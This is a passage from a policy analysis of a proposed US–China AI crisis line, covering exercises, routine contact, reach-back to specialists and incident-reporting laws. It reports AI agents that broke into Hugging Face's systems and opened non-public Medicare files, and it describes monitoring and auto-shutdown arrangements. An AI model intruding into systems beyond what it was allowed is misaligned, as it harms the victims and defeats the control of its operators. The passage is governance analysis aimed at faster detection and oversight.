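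Rival states would find an AI exercise harder to arrange than a nuclear one, because a country that plays its part honestly shows the others which of its networks it cannot monitor and how long it takes to reach an AI company at night. Governments could reduce this problem by inventing the countries, companies and networks, as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue did for its fictional accidents.

The UN International Computing Centre ran a crisis simulation about AI, called "Black Box Decisions", on 6 May 2026 (UNICC, 2026). Participants had to deal with disrupted operations, misinformation and legal problems while struggling to tell malicious activity from legitimate behaviour. The organisers divided them into a technical group and a leadership group. An AI crisis line would need the same division, because the people who understand the AI agent have to explain it to the people who can act. But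 the participants came from UN bodies and other international organisations, so they had little reason to suspect each other of an attack, as states using the line might.

Exercises involving more countries have dealt with ordinary cyberattacks. More than 260 people from over 130 countries attended an ITU drill in 2025. With about two people from each country, such a drill can teach individuals the procedures, but it cannot test whether night staff in one capital can get a decision from officials in another.

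An exercise based on the hospital case could test that. The duty officers of both governments would work from their usual desks at night, and only the organisers would know what the invented agent was doing. Afterwards, each side would read out how it had interpreted the other's messages. A would then learn that B had read "was acting on instructions" as a confession. An equipment check would not have revealed this misunderstanding, because the message arrived promptly and the right person read it.

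Exercises can cause false alarms. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a false missile warning during an unannounced drill. The recorded message that started the drill contained the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill." The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because nobody had prepared one. Staff on an AI line should therefore state at the start and end of every test message that it is a test, and both watch centres should keep a cancellation message ready to send.

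### Does regular contact keep a line open?

Twice-daily calls between North and South Korea did not keep the North from cutting contact. Liaison officers used to call each other at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., but on 7 April 2023 the North stopped answering on both the liaison and military lines. It had also cut the lines in June 2020, after activists in the South sent propaganda leaflets over the border. It restored them in July 2021, then stopped answering again for two months in August because of joint US–South Korean military exercises.

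The calls did let the South learn within hours that the North had stopped answering. If the two sides had tested the line only once a year, the South might have found out in the middle of an emergency.

The American-led UN Command has its own telephone to the North Korean army at Panmunjom, on the border, and the two sides normally check it twice a day. The North ignored that telephone from 2013 to 2018. But in July 2023, three months after it stopped answering the South's calls, the North responded to the Command about an American soldier who had run across the border. The habit of daily calls seems to have had little effect on whom North Korea chose to talk to.

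A government may still receive messages on a line it has stopped answering. In July 2025 South Korea wanted to return six North Koreans whose boats had drifted into its waters, and it sent the time and place of the handover through the UN Command. North Korea did not reply, but its vessels were waiting at the right spot. If Beijing or Washington stopped answering the AI line, the other government should probably keep sending warnings.

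The Indian and Pakistani armies have done better. Officers from their operations directorates speak by phone every Tuesday. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025, the two governments closed their main land crossing and expelled each other's military advisers, and India suspended a treaty on sharing river water. The officers still spoke the following Tuesday, when India complained about firing across the line that divides Kashmir.

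India bombed targets in Pakistan on 7 May. India's director general of military operations, Rajiv Ghai, said he then tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart but was turned down. On 10 May the Pakistani general called him at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed that all firing would stop at 5 p.m. Diplomats, including Americans, had been pressing both governments to stop, and India and the United States disagree about how much that mattered. The telephone let the two generals settle the details within an hour and a half, but it had been just as available on 7 May, when one side did not want to use it.

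These cases cannot show whether routine calls keep a line open. Governments that want to stay in touch are more likely to call each other every week, so that wish may explain both the calls and the line's survival. Fear of accidental clashes also gives the Indian and Pakistani armies a reason to keep talking, as it did the American and Russian forces in Syria. Governments may not have that reason on a line about private companies' software. An AI line will probably also carry many technical messages of a kind that neither of these lines carries.

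### The case for routine messages

Karson and Koh, of IAPS, want the US–China line to carry ordinary business as well as emergencies, with regular exchanges keeping it "operationally warm". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar proposal in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Godek and Elmgren would put routine exchanges in their proposed dialogue instead.

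A test call with no real content gives the staff little practice. If A's duty officer sends B a real notice that a company in A has fixed a flaw in its agents, B's linguist has to translate it, B's specialist has to read it, and someone may have a question. The two sides might then discover, before any crisis, that they use a word differently. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center gets this kind of practice from its notifications.

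Tonga's delegate told the July 2026 meeting that established relationships had brought help quickly after a cyberattack on the country's health system in 2025, and that Tonga, Australia and New Zealand had later publicly named those responsible. The case closely resembles that of the invented hospitals, but Tonga was dealing with friendly states. Regular contact with a rival might also teach each side to recognise the other's excuses.

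During Jimmy Carter's presidency, the Soviets asked Washington not to send ordinary communications over the direct link. The request was reasonable, since an official who receives routine messages every day may be slow to notice an urgent one. The severity field in the message format would help by marking level 1 notices, which can wait until morning. The two governments could also put routine notices on a separate screen, but staff would then get less practice with the emergency equipment.

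Governments can also cancel routine messages to show anger. Beijing could protest against an arms sale to Taiwan by stopping the daily call, with little harm to itself. Washington and Beijing could agree beforehand to continue automatic equipment checks and level 3 messages even if all other messages stopped. Either government could easily break this promise, but doing so would be a more serious step than skipping a routine call.

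### A possible schedule

The schedule below is an illustration, as neither government has announced a test schedule. The hours are rough estimates of staff time for each side, including planning.

| Test | How often | What it checks | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic signal on the main and back-up lines | Every minute | Equipment | Almost none, unless it fails |
| Ten-minute call between duty officers | Daily | Who answers, and whether they can prove who they are | 61 |
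| Routine notice in the agreed format, with translation | Weekly | Form, glossary and linguist | 52 |
| Unannounced night call that makes the duty officer reach a specialist | Monthly | Telephone numbers and call-out rules | 12 |
| Three-hour joint drill for six people on each side | Every three months | Judgement, wording and replies | 120 |
| Twelve-hour joint exercise for 20 people on each side | Yearly | The whole system, up to a senior official | 400 |

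The tests and exercises would take about 645 staff hours a year, or roughly a third of one full-time job. People already on shift with little else to do would handle most of the daily and weekly work. The yearly exercise takes more time than everything else combined, so a budget office would probably try to cut it first. Cutting it would be a mistake if the quarterly drills kept finding messages that the other side had misread, because senior officials would then never see the problem for themselves.

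Washington and Beijing can easily arrange test calls at awkward hours because Beijing is 13 hours ahead in winter and 12 in summer. A 2 p.m. call from Washington in January would reach a Chinese duty officer at 3 a.m. Each side should also call at random times, including holidays, since staff can prepare for a test they expect.

The two governments would have to keep test results from embarrassing either side. If a missed call led to a public complaint, duty officers would start warning each other before a test. The UN office tells each country privately which of its contacts failed to reply, and the two governments could handle missed calls on an AI line the same way.

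The monthly night call takes only an hour, and it would have exposed a serious problem in the hospital case. The diplomat's procedures listed a daytime number for A's AI safety institute, and a test call at 02:00 would have gone unanswered because the office was empty.

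## Bringing technical experts in at speed

If A's AI safety institute had put a scientist on call, the monthly test call at 02:00 would have reached somebody. But an on-call scientist would help only after A's government had learned of an incident, and two incidents in 2026 suggest that most of the delay comes before that point.

A useful warning to another state takes six steps. Someone detects the incident and links it to a particular AI system, then reports it to a government. A specialist judges what the report means, and an official approves sharing it abroad. A linguist translates the message, and a duty officer delivers it.

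### Nine days and twelve weeks

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* summarises a Wall Street Journal account that puts the detection two days before the attack ended, so probably on 11 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that by 16 July Hugging Face had also told the police, though it did not know who was responsible.

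OpenAI found evidence of its own part on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to OpenAI's technical report.

The Medicare case took much longer. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on 18 June, and the company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 55 days later. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency concerned on 10 September, 29 days after that. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the total at 84 days. By Australian dates it was 83, because it was already early on 19 June in Australia when the agent got in.

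Neither case went through a crisis line between governments. The duty officers in the table, one in Washington for the first case and one in Canberra for the second, are hypothetical.

| Date | Event | What the duty officer could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI opens an internal security incident | Nothing, unless OpenAI had volunteered that its systems were behaving oddly |
| 11–13 July | Attack on Hugging Face | At most, that someone was attacking Hugging Face |
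| 16 July | Hugging Face goes public | An AI agent was responsible, but not whose |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link | Which company to call, if OpenAI reported it that day |
| 21 July | OpenAI goes public | The same, from the news |
| 18 June | Agent opens Medicare files | Nothing, since OpenAI had not noticed either |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by now | The company and the portal involved, if OpenAI or Washington had called |
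| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency | The same, if someone had read the email and passed it on |
| 15 September | Agency confirms the weakness and tells Australia's signals intelligence agency | The weakness was real |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it | The same, with specialists now able to help |

It is unclear when OpenAI told the US government about the July attack. A spokesperson told Business Standard that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities (*OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*). Someone had briefed Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, by 23 July, according to a Reuters report published by CNA (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). But Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained in September that OpenAI's written answers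 to him named no agency (Casar, 2026).

### Which delays more staff could shorten

| Step | Time in the evidence | Would more staff on the line help? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9 days for Hugging Face, up to 55 for Medicare | No |
| Report to government | Unclear for Hugging Face, at least 29 days for Medicare | No, though a well-known number to call might |
| Technical judgement | 4 days for Medicare, including a weekend | Yes, if they include a specialist |
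| Permission to share | No published figure | Only if a senior official is on call |
| Translation | 2 to 13 minutes for a first draft in June 1967 | Yes, if no linguist is on shift |
| Delivery | Nearly 36 hours before anyone saw the Medicare email | Yes, if the message comes to the line |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September and nobody saw it until 2:12 p.m. the next day. The agency already had a cybersecurity centre that worked around the clock, but OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Extra night staff would have helped only if one of them had been reading that inbox.

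Assessing the claim took longer than delivering it. The cybersecurity team began to check it properly on Monday 14 September and confirmed it on Tuesday, with help from its own penetration testers (specialists who look for weaknesses by trying to break in). An outside specialist on call might have avoided most of the weekend's delay. The agency rated the incident "low impact", which may explain why nobody hurried, but it could not be sure of that rating until someone had checked.

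OpenAI said it had spent the weeks between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its review covered billions of agent runs, and a company that reported every unusual run would overwhelm governments with false alarms. But once its staff had identified a particular government portal, they could have sent a short first notice and corrected it later, as the nuclear convention allows.

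Companies can probably save more time than governments can. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system finds worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. Staff who cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the July breach. It made that claim after studying the breach, so the next incident will be a fairer test.

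### What the law requires

Governments can also make companies report incidents sooner. The EU, California, New York and China each set a deadline, but their laws differ on who must report which incidents.

| Place | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code says five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
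| California | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| China | Network operators, to the CAC's local offices, sector regulators or the police | One hour for critical infrastructure, two for central government bodies, four for most others | November 2025 |

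The EU row covers the models themselves, under Article 55 of the AI Act. The two-, ten- and 15-day limits that Sidhu and colleagues list come from Article 73 and apply to makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Those makers' main duties have not yet begun.

In the EU, California and New York, the time limit for reporting an incident starts only when the company learns of it or decides that one has occurred. Even the strictest of these laws would not have required a report in the first 55 days of the Medicare case. If the time limits had started on 12 August, a report would have been due by 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU code and 27 August in California. OpenAI wrote to Australia 29 days after that start date, two weeks after the California deadline.

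But the Medicare incident might not have counted under any of them. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien say they think even the July attack probably fell below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. They add that no federal law requires companies to report incidents involving models they use internally. They call for one standard that sets what a report must contain, who receives it and when.

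China's deadlines for reporting incidents are by far the shortest, but they mainly apply to victims. A hospital in Shanghai would have to report an attack on its network within hours. It is less clear that a Chinese AI company would have to report that its own agent had broken into a hospital abroad, which is the report a foreign government would most want Beijing to have.

The reports also go to offices that do not answer crisis lines. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government, but the law does not require it to. The federal government would need an arrangement under which California and New York forward urgent reports to its watch centre at once.

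### How reach-back works

Reach-back is an arrangement for duty staff to consult specialists who are not on shift. At its simplest, it is a list of telephone numbers for specialists who have promised to answer. One specialist is on call for a week, and a second takes over if the first has not called back within ten minutes. The list should include people who know about AI agents, computer networks and biology, because one expert will not know all three.

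The specialist also needs permission to read the message. A full background check for an American Top Secret clearance often takes more than six months, so governments have to start it long before an incident. Executive Order 13526, which sets the US rules on classified information, allows an agency head or someone they have designated to show such information to an uncleared person when there is an imminent threat to life. To use this exception, the duty officer has to reach that official as well as the specialist.

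It would be simpler for government A not to classify the message from government B. B wrote it, so A has no reason to hide it from B. A's own intelligence about the incident can stay secret, since a scientist does not need it to work out whether an AI agent is still running.

Next, the specialist has to reach the company. Australia's signals agency contacted OpenAI's local team on 16 September, six days after the email. The next day it helped arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco, to be held five days later. A standing agreement could have given the agency a phone number staffed at night. It could also require the company to keep its logs, name the employees who may suspend an agent, and specify who pays if they suspend an innocent customer's agent. CAISI's voluntary testing agreements would be a natural place for these terms.

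The company's engineer, the specialist and the duty officer then need a line they can all use. A specialist at home may have no secure telephone, and driving to an office that has one could take an hour. Governments could issue secure mobile phones to everyone on the roster. Otherwise, the three could use an ordinary encrypted call to discuss only the technical facts, and discuss the diplomacy later. An incident that affects the telephone network would rule out such a call, so someone should also know which specialist lives nearest the office.

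Specialists also need to know what they may tell the engineer at the other end. A's government could agree in advance that its specialist may say whether the agent is running, what has been tried and which passwords to cancel. The specialist would need approval from a named official to share anything about an unreleased model's abilities, how its safeguards work or a customer's identity. The specialist would not discuss who was to blame.

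Export law could also be an obstacle, since technical advice to a foreigner can count as an export. American rules exempt some cybersecurity technology exchanged for "cyber incident response", but it is unclear whether that would cover everything a specialist might say about an AI model. The Commerce Department should settle the question before the first call so that the person on duty doesn't have to guess.

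### What nuclear specialists do

The IAEA runs a Response and Assistance Network, in which countries register specialists and equipment they may be willing to lend. After a radiation accident, a government can ask the agency for help, and the agency looks for a suitable offer. Some specialists travel, while others stay in their own countries and send advice based on measurements or medical records.

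Under a 1986 convention, the country that asks for help normally keeps overall control of the work on its territory, and both sides must protect confidential information they learn through that work. Each government still decides whether to send its people, so registration does not guarantee a fast response. The network's main advantage is that nobody has to start by finding out who has the right skills.

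The United States responds to nuclear emergencies with both telephone advice and teams that travel. If border guards detect radiation they cannot explain, on-call scientists at the national laboratories can examine the reading remotely. The Energy Department also has regional teams that plan to set out within about four hours of a call. Remote advice is the better model for AI incidents, because a company can send a log across the world in seconds.

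The teams that travel abroad take much longer. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, and American specialists with equipment for measuring radiation from the air reached Japan on 16 March and made their first flight the next day. The US government soon passed the results to Japan, where the nuclear regulator and the science ministry received them. Japanese officials admitted in 2012 that neither body had passed them to the prime minister's office.

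An AI specialist depends on the company's logs, whereas a nuclear team can measure a release with its own detectors, without the plant operator's cooperation.

### When the expert works for the company

The person who knows most about a misbehaving AI agent is often an engineer at the company that made it. That engineer may also be worried about a lawsuit, the share price or a colleague's job. Governments have to consult these engineers anyway, so they must decide which of the engineers' statements to trust.

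Some company claims are easy to check. If Company X says it has suspended the agent, B's hospitals will soon see whether their network has stopped failing. Claims that no other copies are running, or that the company had no earlier warning, are much harder to check. A's specialist should ask for the records behind such claims. A's reply should attribute the claims to the company, as in "Company X tells us that no other copies are running", so that B can judge how far to trust them.

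Outside reviewers help only if they can see enough. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the July attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Casar gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. He also calls the reviewers "hand-picked" and objects that they had only six days of supervised access. OpenAI's own report covers events from April to 20 July, so the company disclosed some events outside the reviewers' period, but readers have to take its word for those.

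Casar adds in the letter that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let its tests continue both times. A company's engineer might well leave that out of a first call with the government.

Specialists could declare past employers and shareholdings when they join the roster. This would be better than banning anyone with ties to an AI company, which would exclude many of the best candidates. If a call concerns a company that a specialist has declared, that specialist could explain how its systems work while a second one makes the judgement. An engineer from a rival company would not be a neutral substitute, as she may have reasons to make the incident sound worse.

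Officials have interests too. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to fix the portal, but publicity could also have embarrassed his agency. A watch centre that needs the affected agency's permission to share information could wait a long time for it.

### A specialist on every shift, or one on call

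A government could avoid waking anyone by keeping a specialist in the watch centre at all times. This means covering 8,760 hours a year, plus 274 for a 15-minute overlap at each of three daily handovers, or 9,034 in total. If a full-time employee works 1,650 hours a year on shift, after leave, public holidays, sickness and training, filling one seat takes 5.5 people. In practice the government would need six, because five could cover the seat only if they were rarely ill.

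The alternative is six specialists with other jobs, each on call for one week in six. If between them they answer 50 calls a year at four hours each, spend 12 hours on the monthly tests and train for 40 hours each, they will work 452 hours a year. The cost estimates below assume that the government also pays a quarter of the normal hourly rate for the 128 hours a week when the specialist is on standby outside office hours. They use the salaries of $122,000 to $158,000 that the Pentagon offers its hotline translators, before overheads.

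| | Specialist on every shift | Specialist on call |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6, full-time | 6, who keep their other jobs |
| Working hours a year | 9,034 | 452 |
| Yearly cost | $730,000 to $950,000 | $130,000 to $170,000 |
| Time until the specialist starts work | A minute or two | 15 to 30 minutes |

The last row is an assumption, and AI specialists may cost much more than translators. The ratio matters more than the totals. A specialist on every shift costs five to six times as much and saves perhaps 20 minutes a call. In B's sample message, the agent had moved to three more servers in 50 minutes, so at that rate it would reach about one more during a 20-minute wait. Avoiding that wait might be worth the extra money if the next server controls patients' ventilators.

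The line may be very quiet. If it carried only four urgent messages a year, as the nuclear centres did for cyber incidents, the specialists would spend about 2,250 hours on shift per message. Good testers would soon leave, and those who stayed would fall behind on the models they were supposed to understand. If specialists were on call instead, they could keep testing models during the day.

Keeping technical specialists on call therefore looks like the better choice at first, with a duty officer and a linguist on every shift. The watch centre would then need about 11 full-time people, compared with 17 if a specialist were always in the room. After a level 3 message, the on-call specialists could work shifts in the centre for a few days. The governments should reconsider this arrangement if such messages began to arrive every week.

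Some agents will act too fast for either arrangement. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond quickly. Similarly, a standing agreement could require the company to suspend an agent as soon as the duty officer asks and raise any objections afterwards. That would put a lot of trust in a duty officer who cannot tell whether the report is right, so it would suit only level 3 messages that the officer has authenticated.

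### The hospital call with reach-back

B's message arrives at 02:00, and A's duty officer calls B's watch centre to confirm it. At 02:05 she pages the on-call specialist. He rings back seven minutes later and immediately says that he left Company X in the spring and still owns some of its shares. She keeps him on the line because he knows how the company's agents work, but also pages the second person on the roster.

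The company's night engineer answers at 02:18 and suspends the account at 02:25. B sends its promised update at 02:30, saying that the agent has stopped moving.

The engineer says no other copies are running. The second specialist, who has joined the call, asks to see the list of active sessions. The engineer would rather speak to the company's lawyer first. So the diplomat drafting A's reply writes that Company X has suspended the agent and reports no other copies, and adds, "We have not yet been able to check this."
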